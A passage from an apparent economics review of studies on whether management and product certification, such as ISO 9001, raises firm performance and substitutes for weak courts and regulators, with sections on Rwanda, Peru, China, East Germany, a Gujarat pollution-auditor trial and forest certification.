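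Experiments with better management provide a benchmark. *Process Standards and Management Practices* (Alfaro-Serrano, 2019) describes a trial in which Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile firms months of help from a leading American consultancy, which would have cost about $250,000 per firm at market prices. After a year, the help had raised total factor productivity by 16.6 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. This measures output relative to labour and capital together, so it isn't directly comparable with output per worker.

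A standard production function allows a rough conversion. Let output be

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where A is total factor productivity, K is capital and L is labour. If a firm buys more machines as it becomes more productive, so that capital grows in step with output, then output per worker is proportional to A^(3/2). The Indian gain would then become 1.166^(3/2) − 1, or about 26 per cent. For output per worker to rise by 75 per cent, total factor productivity would have to rise by about 45 per cent. One programme did achieve a gain of that size. Alfaro-Serrano reports Giorcelli's finding that Italian firms that received American management assistance were 49 per cent more productive after 15 years. But that programme sent managers to visit American factories for eight to twelve weeks and followed up with three years of expert visits. After one year the gain was 15.1 per cent.

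A certificate usually involves much less help than these programmes, so it would be surprising if it raised productivity by more than they did in their first year. Other studies of certification suggest smaller effects. The World Bank cites an estimate that ISO 9001 raised labour productivity in Colombian manufacturing by 12 per cent. If the effect were the same in Africa, certified manufacturers there must have been about 56 per cent more productive than the others before certification, since 1.56 × 1.12 is about 1.75. Goedhuys and Mohnen find that larger and older firms, firms closer to the technological frontier and firms that trade internationally are more likely to hold a certificate. The 75 per cent is therefore better read as an upper limit than as the effect a typical firm can expect.

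Alfaro-Serrano's own study comes closer to an experiment with certification itself. The Peruvian government offered firms a subsidy, averaging $11,000, to adopt and certify standards such as ISO 9001. Reviewers scored each application and funded those above a threshold. Firms just above the threshold should closely resemble firms just below it, so a difference between them is probably due to the subsidy. The subsidy made firms more likely to get certified. Three years later, subsidised firms scored 0.13 higher on a 0-to-1 index of management practices, a gain equal to a third of the average score. They got better at monitoring their work and setting targets, which the standards didn't prescribe, but didn't change how they rewarded employees. The estimated increase in sales per worker was large but not statistically significant.

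The evidence from Peru that certification can improve how a firm works is therefore better than the evidence from the surveys. Alfaro-Serrano attributes the improvement to the requirement that firms document their processes to get certified, which makes it easier for managers to collect data on those processes.

Bai, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Striving for quality*, show how much certified firms can differ from others from the start. In Rwanda, they matched the national standards board's records with tax records. Just over 40 per cent of certified firms had exported at some point, compared with less than 10 per cent of the others. Certified firms were also larger and older on average. To reduce the effect of these differences on their estimates, Bai and colleagues compare each certified firm with similar firms that never certified, before and after certification. Two years after certification,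 revenue was about 35 per cent higher and employment about 30 per cent higher than they would expect without it. Output per worker showed no clear change.

The Rwandan firms therefore grew without becoming noticeably more productive, which fits signalling better than internal improvement. They had no more business customers at home than before, but sold about 50 per cent more to each. They also became more likely to export to other countries in sub-Saharan Africa, though not to the rest of the world. The most common Rwandan certificate, a product certificate called the S-Mark, is recognised across the East African Community. Firms that held only ISO management-system certificates showed no significant gains, though some of these subgroups may have been too small for gains to show up. Since ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, this last result is more relevant to AI than the average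 for all certificates.

Estimates from more elaborate statistical methods can still be hard to believe. *Unlocking Global Markets* (Wadho and Chaudhry, 2025) studies textile and clothing firms in Pakistan. To deal with selection, it uses an instrumental variable, which must affect a firm's exports only through whether the firm gets certified. The variable is how common certification is among non-competing firms in the same district. The paper estimates that certification raises the likelihood of exporting by 44 percentage points, multiplies export volume almost tenfold and raises output per worker more than fourfold.

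These effects are far larger than the African ones. The method works only if a district's certified firms have no connection with its exports except through certification. But a district with good roads, reliable electricity and visiting foreign buyers is likely to have both more certified firms and more exports. Some of the estimated effect of certification would then be due to those other advantages.

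### The World Bank's tally

The World Bank's review covers 28 quantitative studies published since 1999, of which 26 appeared in peer-reviewed journals and 17 concern low- or middle-income countries. It groups their results by outcome and counts a study twice if it examines two standards, so the totals for each outcome are numbers of results, not studies.

| Outcome | Results | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
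|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit | 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Employment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wages | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Productivity | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Exports | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 48 results, 41 are positive. This is good evidence that certified firms usually do better than others across many countries, industries and standards, but weaker evidence that certification is the reason. The World Bank found no randomised trial or other experiment that robustly corrected for selection, and warns that not all of the studies adequately address it. For example, Levine and Toffel's study of California counts as the insignificant result for productivity because the firms that adopted ISO 9001 were already more productive than average.

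Publication bias may also have inflated the count, since researchers find it easier to publish an effect than the absence of one. The World Bank acknowledges this risk, and its preference for frequently cited studies could make it worse if striking results attract more citations. The count also gives a small, uncertain effect the same weight as a large, precise one.

All three negative results come from coffee farms with organic certificates. In Ethiopia, organic certification lowered farmers' incomes because the required methods reduced yields. In Uganda, a combined Fairtrade and organic certificate lowered income and productivity, and the higher price did not make up for the smaller harvest. These standards require farmers to give up some output to meet rules on how they grow their coffee. In a tally of firm performance, this counts as a failure, even if the land and the people nearby are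 better off.

The review also offers little evidence on substitution, because a positive average effect is compatible with a b3 of either sign. The only study it describes that compares countries with stronger and weaker institutions is Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen (2013). The review does report one case in which government policy made certification more valuable. Environmental labels increased Chinese firms' profitability more when public procurement favoured green products, so the state added to the labels' value as a customer rather than by imposing penalties.

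Manders's doctoral thesis, *Implementation and Impact of ISO 9001*, uses meta-analysis to put the results of many studies on a common scale, combine them, and test why they differ. It finds that ISO 9001 brings operational and market benefits in most cases, and that the size of the benefits depends on a country's economic development and national culture. Both may vary with the quality of courts, so a regression that includes only an enforcement score could attribute to courts differences that are due to wealth or culture.

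### What the surveys cannot separate

Selection can make certification look like a substitute for institutional enforcement even where certification has no effect. Suppose that two countries each have five firms, with outputs of 60, 70, 80, 100 and 190, and that certification doesn't change any firm's output. In the country with weak institutions, certification is hard to obtain, and only the firm with the highest output gets certified. In the country with strong institutions, the top three do.

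| Invented figures | Average output, certified | Average output, uncertified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 190 | 77.5 | 112.5 |
| Strong institutions | 123.3 | 65 | 58.3 |

A researcher who ran the regression on these ten firms would estimate b3 at about −54 and conclude that certification was a substitute for institutions. Controlling for size, age and exports would reduce the error if those variables explained why the best firm did best, but not if the reason was its manager's talent, which the survey did not measure.

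Most of the studies also record certification as a yes-or-no variable. A firm with a strict certifier and a firm that bought its certificate from a lenient one both get a 1. So do a firm certified last month and one certified ten years ago, although Manders finds that benefits vary with time since certification. Manders also finds that not all employees in a certified company use ISO 9001 in their daily work. Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen's 2013 measure does not distinguish quality certificates from environmental ones.

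The average certificate may not mean the same thing in every country, which complicates the comparison between them. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch, 2018) studies cooperation between accreditation bodies. A certificate that other countries' bodies recognise may have a very different value to a foreign buyer than one from an unaccredited local certifier. If firms in weakly governed countries use foreign certifiers more often, b3 partly measures the difference between certifiers. The surveys would then show only that a trusted certificate helps in a country with weak courts, not that certification in general does.

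The effect of institutions is also hard to isolate when each country has a single score. A survey of 40,000 firms in 115 countries has only 115 observations of national corruption. Countries with weak institutions tend to be poorer, with worse roads, less education and older machinery. Any of these could change what a firm gains from a certificate, and surveying more firms in the same countries would not separate their effects from those of institutions.

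Bai and colleagues plan to address selection with a randomised trial in Rwanda. They will randomly choose which eligible applicants enter a programme that helps firms meet standards and pays their certification fees. A laboratory will test products from both groups. If the supported firms sell more but their products are no better, the certificate probably worked as a signal. If the products improve, the firms upgraded. The trial can show what support for certification does for a firm in Rwanda, but to estimate b3, researchers also need firms that face courts of different quality, either across countries or across provinces within one country.

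## Comparisons within countries: China, India, Germany and the United States

Cross-country surveys compare firms that operate under different laws, currencies, taxes and accreditation bodies, any of which may vary along with the quality of the courts. Firms within one country share most of these conditions. If certification benefits firms more in provinces with bad courts than in provinces with good ones, national law and the national accreditation body cannot explain the difference. Provinces still differ in wealth, roads and schooling, though usually less than countries do.

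Selection is also easier to deal with inside one country, because tax or customs records often follow the same firms for years. Suppose a certified firm sells 165 and a comparable uncertified firm sells 108, so that the certified firm appears to do 53 per cent better. If the two sold 150 and 100 before certification, they have since grown by 10 and 8 per cent, and only the difference of about 2 percentage points could be due to certification. Comparing changes removes the influence of anything constant about a firm, such as a gifted founder, but not of other changes that coincide with certification, such as the arrival of a new export manager in the same year.

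### Regions with better and worse institutions

China suits a within-country comparison because its regions are governed very unevenly and it had more ISO 9000 certificates than any other country in 2009 (257,076). Among 878 Chinese manufacturing and service firms, those with certified management practices had more success with new products. Certification substituted for local institutions, in that this advantage was smaller where those institutions were better.

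New products are a good test for a signalling effect. Buyers can ask others about a pump that has been on sale for ten years, but they can judge a new pump by little except what they know of its maker. Signalling may still not explain the result, because firms in badly governed regions may have more to learn from a standard, and only the best of them may get certified.

Foreign-owned firms can usually draw on their parent's management, so they have less to learn from certification, and any gain is more likely to come from how outsiders see them than from better routines. *Is certification an effective legitimacy strategy for foreign firms in emerging markets?* follows 319 subsidiaries of multinationals in China from 1998 to 2009 and finds that certification raised their profitability. The size of the increase varied with how far the region had moved towards a market economy. The paper argues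 that certification helps most when a subsidiary has not already gained acceptance by adapting to local practices.

Montiel, Husted and Christmann (2012), in *Using private management standard certification to reduce information asymmetries in corrupt environments*, make a related argument about environmental management in Mexico. If people believe officials take bribes to overlook violations, a clean regulatory record proves little, and a private certificate becomes more valuable as evidence of good conduct. Corruption in environmental policy specifically should therefore make firms more likely to seek certification. The argument requires that people trust the certifier more than the inspector, and it does not address what firms gain from certification or how much they pollute afterwards.

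After German reunification in 1990, firms in the former East Germany came under West German law, but their products still had a reputation for being old-fashioned and technically inferior. *The economic consequences of ISO 9000 Certification in East and West German firms* (Beck and Walgenbach, 2009) examines sales per employee at 931 mechanical engineering firms. In 1996, 266 of them had a certificate, 373 were applying for one, and 292 had no plans to. Beck and Walgenbach expected a certificate to be worth more to eastern firms than to western ones, because it would change customers' opinion of them more.

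In West Germany, certified firms sold about 17 per cent more per employee than similar firms with no plans to certify, and in East Germany they sold about 30 per cent more. The following figures come from Beck and Walgenbach's coefficients, with sales per employee at an uncertified West German firm set to 100.

| Sales per employee | No certificate planned | Certified | Added by certification |
|---|---|---|---|
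| East Germany | 52 | 68 | 16 |
| West Germany | 100 | 117 | 17 |

Certification thus looks like a substitute for a good location in percentage terms and, very slightly, like a complement in absolute terms. But neither conclusion is reliable, because the difference between East and West was not statistically significant. The sample included only about 40 certified East German firms, and the data are compatible with an East German effect from 7 per cent smaller to 34 per cent larger than the West German one. When Beck and Walgenbach compared certified firms with applicants instead, the extra East German gain disappeared.

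The table is more informative about whether certification can fully replace institutional enforcement. Certification closed 16 points of a 48-point gap, so a certified East German firm still sold about a third less per employee than a West German firm without a certificate. East German firms had the same laws as their western competitors by then, so most of the gap must have had causes other than the law, such as old equipment and lost markets, which a certificate could do little about.

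One result did differ between the two regions. East German firms that had applied for a certificate but not yet received it had sales per employee about 15 per cent higher than firms with no plans to apply, while there was no such difference in the West. Beck and Walgenbach suggest that customers in the East rewarded the intention to improve, or that eastern firms advertised their applications better. Selection is at least as likely. Applicants had no certificate to show and may not have finished their quality systems, so the firms that applied may simply have been those recovering fastest. The evidence is also weak, since the difference between the regions is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

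Beck and Walgenbach tried to correct for selection. They wanted to match each certified firm with a similar uncertified one, but had too few uncertified firms. So they estimated how likely each firm was to be certified, given its size, staff and technology, and controlled for that likelihood. This accounts for larger firms being more likely to be certified, but not for differences the questionnaire didn't measure.

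### When foreign buyers distrust the country

A poor national reputation could also make a certificate worth less. In *Do third-party certifications work in a weak institutional environment?* (2020), Lamin and Livanis examine whether certification can lower the performance of firms that are based in countries with weak institutions and get certified to appeal to foreign customers. They argue that foreign customers judge such firms to be of poor quality because of where they come from, which greatly reduces the value of a certificate. They call this handicap a "liability of national origin". In a summary for managers, they report that firms in advanced economies tend to benefit more from certification, and warn firms in developing economies that the benefits may not justify the cost.

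Beck and Walgenbach also assume that customers think badly of a region's products, but they predict the opposite. Both predictions can be correct, as the stove market shows. Suppose foreign buyers pay 100 for a good stove and 60 for a bad one, and certification costs a stove maker 10. Good makers always pass the audit. If buyers trust the certificate, they think bad makers pass one time in five; if they don't trust it, they think bad makers pass four times in five. Suppose also that good and bad makers are equally likely to apply, and that so few are certified that an uncertified stove still sells for the average value of the country's stoves.

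| What foreign buyers believe | Price without certificate | Price with certificate | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the country's makers are good; certificate trusted | 80 | 93.3 | 13.3 |
| A fifth are good; certificate trusted | 68 | 82.2 | 14.2 |
| A fifth are good; certificate distrusted | 68 | 69.5 | 1.5 |

The certificate loses value when buyers distrust the auditors as well as the makers. Distrust of the makers alone does not reduce its value, and here raises it slightly. A maker that pays 10 for certification when buyers distrust both ends up 8.5 worse off, so certification can lower a firm's performance even if no buyer holds the certificate against it.

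East German firms had little reason to fear this, since their customers were unlikely to think that a German certifier would be honest in the west but corrupt in the east. A firm certified by an unfamiliar body in a country known for bribery has more reason to worry. Lamin and Livanis find that the distortion is weaker in well-established industries, where certificates are more reliable. They think certification is worth least to firms in less established industries in developing countries with weak regulators.

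Part of the disagreement with the surveys could come from the audience. Domestic customers also know that local firms vary and may use a certificate to choose among them, whereas the foreign customers whom Lamin and Livanis describe dismiss all firms from the country. But this cannot explain the whole disagreement, because some of the evidence for substitution also concerns foreign customers. Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen found that certification mattered most for exporting where institutional voids were severe, and Clougherty and Grajek found that it increased the exports of developing countries but not of developed ones. The second result is hard to reconcile with larger benefits for firms in advanced economies.

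The choice of outcome probably explains more, because a firm can export more without making more money. An importer may refuse to consider an uncertified supplier from a poor country, and then pay a certified one a low price because of where it comes from. Certification would increase such a firm's exports but return less than it cost. Lamin and Livanis are therefore best read as qualifying the survey results on exports. They give a reason to doubt that more exports mean a larger overall gain, and they show that the signal depends on whose judgement the certificate rests on.

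Foreign buyers did respond to certification in India's software industry. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* examines certification to the capability maturity model (CMM), an American scheme that rates how well a software developer controls its processes, between 1997 and 2002. Certified firms' exports rose significantly, but their cost structure did not improve. The paper concludes that CMM certification worked mainly by showing potential customers what a firm could do. This fits the case where buyers distrust a country but trust the certificate, since customers in the United States already knew the model. The paper also found that firms that were already more cost-effective or sold more abroad were more likely to seek certification.

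Environmental certificates seem to have done worse. Among firms in China, India and Pakistan, ISO 14001 certification lowered operating profits and market value, and the losses were larger where institutions and environmental protection were weak. Firms with political connections lost more, and firms with a record of social responsibility lost less. Theory predicts some of this, because an environmental certificate obliges a firm to spend money on benefits that go mostly to its neighbours, and where regulators are weak the firm doesn't get lighter inspections in return. Weak enforcement may make environmental certification less rewarding for firms, the opposite of the survey results for productivity and exports.

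### The same firms over time

Peru exports more fresh asparagus than any other country, and nearly all of its crop goes abroad. In *The Impact of Private Food Standards on Developing Countries' Export Performance*, Schuster and Maertens (2015) combined customs records from 1993 to 2011 with a survey of 87 exporters. They studied private standards such as GlobalGAP, which covers how farmers grow fruit and vegetables. Hardly any firms were certified in 2000, but more than a third were by 2011. The average certified firm exported 2,664 tonnes in 2011 and the average uncertified firm 828, but the certified firms had already been the larger exporters before certification.

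Schuster and Maertens then estimated the effect of certification on whether a firm exported at all in a given year, using increasingly demanding methods.

| Method | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Control for the firm's observed characteristics | 20.9 | Yes |
| Also control for whether it exported the year before | 10.1 | Yes |
| Also remove everything constant about the firm | 11.3 | No |
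| Also use past data to reduce reverse causation | 8.9 | No |

The results for total export volume and value follow the same pattern. Among firms that exported in a given year, certification had no significant effect under any method on how much they exported. Schuster and Maertens found no evidence that private standards promote exports.

That conclusion is fair, but it is weaker than a finding that certification has no effect. Accounting for past exports removes about half of the original estimate. The other half hardly changes under the more demanding methods, and loses statistical significance mainly because those methods are less precise. The last estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 24. The study shows more firmly that a simple comparison of these firms would have overstated the effect of certification at least twofold.

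There are also two reasons why certificates might have mattered little in this trade. Peruvian exporters had regular buyers before private standards spread, and buyers who had dealt with a firm for years had little to learn from its certificate. Peru had also issued its own standards for handling and growing asparagus in 2001 and 2003. Only 3 per cent of the firms considered a certificate for growing methods indispensable for exporting, and 13 per cent said this of a certificate for processing.

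The evidence from Argentina is more favourable. Schuster and Maertens report that Volpe-Martincus, Castresana and Castagnino (2010) found that ISO certification improved the export performance of Argentine firms across many industries. Schuster and Maertens suspect that earlier studies overestimated the effect because they did not control for past exports and for lasting differences between firms. The point about lasting differences seems too strong for the Argentine study, which by their own account compared changes over time in matched firms, and so removed constant differences. Their better objection is that firms choose when to get certified, so a firm that expects a large foreign order may get its certificate just before its exports rise.

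Both results could be right. The Argentine sample included many industries whose foreign buyers may have known little about their suppliers, and Schuster and Maertens think certificates may have a larger effect in such industries. They make the same point about Henson and colleagues' study of fresh-produce exporters in ten African countries, where GlobalGAP certification increased export revenue. The African exporters were newer to the trade than Peruvian asparagus firms, so buyers had more to learn about them from a certificate.

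Bai and colleagues faced the same problem in Rwanda that arose in Peru. The exports of firms that later got certified already differed from those of similar firms before certification, so Bai and colleagues do not claim that certification increased the volume of exports. The firms' revenue had shown no unusual trend before certification, which makes the estimated gain in revenue more credible. The gains in revenue and employment were concentrated in manufacturing and agribusiness, with little or no gain in services.

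Many small firms never export, so a certificate can help them only if customers at home value it. *Just a Piece of Paper?* (2021) uses surveys from 2013 and 2015 to study 1,877 small Vietnamese manufacturers that sold only within the country. About 22 per cent had a domestic quality or environmental certificate, which only Vietnam recognises, while fewer than 3 per cent had an international one such as ISO 9001. Sales grew faster in firms with a domestic certificate, after allowing for improvements in their operations and for international certificates. The paper treats the remaining difference as evidence that the certificate signals good management to customers. The link was stronger for businesses run by women, who may have more trouble getting customers to recognise good management.

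A certificate without international recognition can thus be associated with growth in a country where enforcement is patchy. However, the surveys had no question about domestic quality certificates until 2015, so the data do not identify which firms had one in 2013. Some firms may have grown first and paid for a certificate afterwards.

Trifković, in *Spillover effects of international standards*, uses the 2011 and 2013 rounds of the same survey programme to study how workers benefit from these standards. She estimates that firms with an international standard pay wages over 70 per cent higher, and are much more likely to offer permanent contracts and to pay for social and health insurance. One mechanism she proposes is that the standards require firms to respect national labour law. An auditor who checks whether workers have contracts and insurance does part of a labour inspector's job.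 Only about 43 per cent of the surveyed firms paid for insurance in 2012, which suggests that state inspection left large gaps.

The 70 per cent is hard to believe as an effect of certification. Trifković deals with selection by using whether any firm in a district is certified to predict whether a given firm there is. As with the Pakistani textile firms, this works only if districts with certified firms don't pay higher wages for some other reason, but prosperous industrial districts pay higher wages anyway. Her method also gives larger effects than a simple regression, while in Peru the more careful methods gave smaller ones. Even if auditors get firms to obey labour law, they are helping to enforce rules that a legislature has written.

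### The United States

American studies show the effects of certification where courts and regulators are comparatively strong. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared firms in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. Payroll, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. But the World Bank's review noted that the adopters were already more productive than average. Trifković adds that Levine and Toffel had data on firms, not individual workers, so they could not tell whether adopters paid the same people more or hired people who would have earned more anywhere.

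In *The financial impact of ISO 9000 certification in the United States*, Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) studied publicly traded manufacturers. They matched each certified firm with others in its industry that had been of similar size or profitability before certification. Certified firms did better afterwards, but the size and timing of the gain depended on which firms they were compared with. Studies with only one comparison group may therefore be misleading, especially surveys that compare certified firms with all others.

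These results make it unlikely that selection is peculiar to poor countries. Californian adopters were ahead before they started, as were Indian software firms and Peruvian asparagus exporters. This would not matter for substitution if the head start were equally large everywhere. In a simple comparison of certified and other firms,

estimated b3 = true b3 + (head start where institutions are strong − head start where they are weak)

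so equal head starts cancel out. Certification looks like a substitute when it isn't one only if the head start is larger where institutions are weak, as in the earlier example of ten firms. No study has yet measured the head start in the same way in enough countries to say how much of the apparent substitution it explains.

Selection cannot easily explain all of the American evidence, though. *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 quality management standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed manufacturing facilities for 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers. If certified facilities grew only because they were better run, it is not obvious why the effect would depend on how easily buyers could learn about them.

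Certificates, then, can still be valuable where courts are reliable, because a buyer who can sue over a faulty part still doesn't know in advance which supplier's parts will fail. The Peruvian and American results suggest that a certificate's commercial value depends heavily on how little buyers know about a firm. Weak courts and poorly informed buyers are often found in the same places, so a regression that measures only the quality of courts will attribute some of the effect of buyers' lack of information to weak courts.

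## Experiments and close studies of auditors

A buyer who knows little about a firm learns something from its certificate only if the auditor inspected the firm properly and reported the result honestly. Surveys and trade records can show which firms hold a certificate, but not how their auditors behaved. To check the auditors' work, researchers need to measure the same things independently. An experiment with polluting factories in India produced thousands of these independent measurements.

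### A trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The environmental regulator there, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to the perceived failure of the Board's inspections, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as a firm does when it wants an ISO 9001 certificate. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Board.

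The court's scheme included safeguards against the conflict of interest. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike it off for a false report. These safeguards did little. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the required measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report for one of the trial's funders, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business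 because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's measurements, unannounced and usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched these repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

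Late in the second year the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling their auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73 per cent of plants, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. A reading in that range shows compliance without being low enough to arouse suspicion. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, which would have had little reason to pay for a worse reading. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

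The pattern was similar for other pollutants. The figures in the following table are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates. Those in the last row also depend on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
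| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent but did not disappear. Auditors in the new system placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with only 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. These auditors clearly knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem. The difference also did not arise simply because the new system attracted more honest firms.

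Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at plants in the old system and 150 at plants in the new one. The limit was 30 for plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. Many plants thus reduced their pollution but still exceeded the legal limits, and the share of readings within the limits rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points.

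A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They consider the uncapped figure more accurate, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. By either estimate, better auditing reduced harm to people outside the firm.

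### What the court and the regulator contributed

Private auditors measured plants' pollution in Gujarat, but a court had ordered the audits and a regulator received the reports. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, almost 10 per cent of plants had their water or electricity cut off for some time in the year before the trial. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and the plants with the highest readings cut their pollution most. This suggests they were responding to the risk of punishment.

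A plant that breaks the limit faces

expected penalty = chance that the auditor reports it × chance that the Board acts × size of the penalty

The new audits raised the chance that a violation was reported from about 35 to 86 per cent. If the Board fined one reported violation in ten 100,000 rupees, the expected penalty would rise from 3,500 to 8,600 rupees, and a plant that could clean its waste water for 5,000 would now do so. If the Board never acted, the expected penalty would be zero under both systems, and honest audits would give the plant no added reason to clean up. On this reasoning, truthful audits and enforcement are complements.

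The trial does not test this directly, because the same Board oversaw both groups of plants. Its data therefore cannot be used to estimate b3, the change in the effect of auditing as enforcement becomes stronger. A second experiment, on a larger, overlapping group of plants, did change one part of enforcement, by raising the average number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Citations for violations more than doubled, but costly sanctions such as disconnection hardly increased. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues estimate that pollution fell by 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They think the threat of sanctions was still too remote to have much effect. But the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall as large as the one the audits produced.

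About 30 per cent of plants in Gujarat submitted no audit report in a typical year, and many went unpunished, although the Board could close a plant for this. The Board punished often enough for plants to fear it but lacked reliable information about which plants to punish. Private auditors could therefore do much of an inspector's measuring, but the Board still had to impose penalties. A large customer could conceivably take the Board's place by dropping any supplier with a bad audit, but the buyers of Gujarat's textiles have little reason to do so because they do not drink the water downstream.

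The auditors' reputations also depended on the Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, ask how good auditors survived in a market where false reports were so cheap, and propose that these auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from the Board. Plants with better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, and better auditors appeared to earn more from both auditing and consulting, though the estimates of pay are imprecise. The difference in penalties could also arise because cleaner plants hire better auditors. If the proposal is right, reputation is a less reliable safeguard than Strausz's model implies, because a trusted auditor could sell some clients protection that a less trusted one could not.

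### Certifiers that nobody checks

Henn, Larreguy and Marshall (2020), in *You get what you pay for*, study a Mexican programme that certified investments in municipal services. Municipal governments assessed themselves, and outside institutions validated the results. Residents cannot quickly see whether their government has invested in, say, better water pipes, so a certificate could in principle reward governments that do. Henn and colleagues compare changes over time and find that the programme did not improve services on average. Services improved only where the outside institution was unlikely to be corruptible and the government was probably honest.

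Ullah and colleagues, by contrast, found that a certificate helps a firm's sales more where corruption is high. Both findings can be correct, because this one concerns the certificate's value to the firm that holds it, while the earlier one is about the services the certificate was meant to improve.

For *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (2019), Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral interviewed 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors between 2014 and 2016. The interviewees described several ways to get a certificate without earning it. Some firms put their name on a copy of another firm's certificate, and some buy one from an unaccredited certifier. The most common method is probably to submit copied paperwork to an accredited certifier, which issues a genuine certificate. Other firms have consultants write a full quality system that the staff never use, and invent records for the yearly audits.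 About 70 per cent of interviewees thought forgeries were a minority of the false certificates, because real but undeserved ones were so easy to get. One reported an offer of a certificate for the equivalent of 6,000 euros.

Nearly 90 per cent of the interviewees mentioned lax audits, and about 70 per cent said that certifiers might renew a certificate without visiting the firm. Some certifiers helped a firm set up its quality system and then audited their own work. One consultant had advised a certifier whose new Chinese office sent its American office some 700 certificates for approval within a few weeks. The American office recognised them as fakes, closed the Chinese office and reported it.

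The interviews cannot show how many Chinese certificates are false. The researchers found some interviewees through others, who may share their opinions, and nobody checked a random sample of certificates. A survey by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization offers some support for the interviewees' accounts, because close to 12 per cent of recently certified organisations said they had needed less than three months, when 12 to 18 months is normal.

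The interviewees' conduct is better evidence. Several managers ignored ISO certificates and audited certified suppliers as thoroughly as any others, which removes the saving that buyers should get from sharing one audit. Certificates were also hard to check, since China had no central database of them and an enquiry to the certifier could take weeks. Some interviewees trusted certificates from leading international certifiers more.

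This account is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that certified Chinese firms had more success with new products, especially in badly governed regions. Perhaps less experienced buyers still trusted the certificate, or customers required it without believing it, as they did in the stove market with the lenient auditor.

### Stricter certifiers and firms that can leave

An obvious remedy is to expel lenient certifiers. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2023) estimates what would happen if the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) did this. The FSC is a non-profit whose standard for sustainable forestry covers roughly a tenth of the world's wood production. Several certifiers compete to audit forests for the same label, and buyers see only the label, so forest managers have an incentive to look for a lenient certifier.

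Isman builds a structural model of how certifiers and forest managers make decisions, using data to estimate what they care about. She can then simulate rules that nobody has tried. In the model, certifiers set prices, managers choose a certifier or go without, and certifiers audit the forests. To get or keep the certificate, a manager must correct any violation the certifier reports. The data cover forests that held an FSC certificate for at least a year between 2015 and 2019. Certifiers differed considerably in strictness, and managers were willing to pay substantially more for relatively lenient ones.

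When Isman simulates a higher minimum strictness, the forests that remain certified become more sustainable, but fewer managers take part. As the minimum increases, total sustainability across certified and uncertified forests first rises and then falls. An invented example with 100 forests shows why.

| Certifiers | Forests that stay certified | Improvement per certified forest | Total improvement |
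|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Moderately strict | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Very strict | 30 | 3 | 90 |

Isman concludes that the FSC could reduce harm further. But a voluntary label can never reach the 300 points that the strict standard would achieve if every forest met it. A law requiring strict audits might reach that total, and it would still achieve 210 points if 30 per cent of forests ignored it, which is about the share of plants in Gujarat that ignored the duty to submit an audit.

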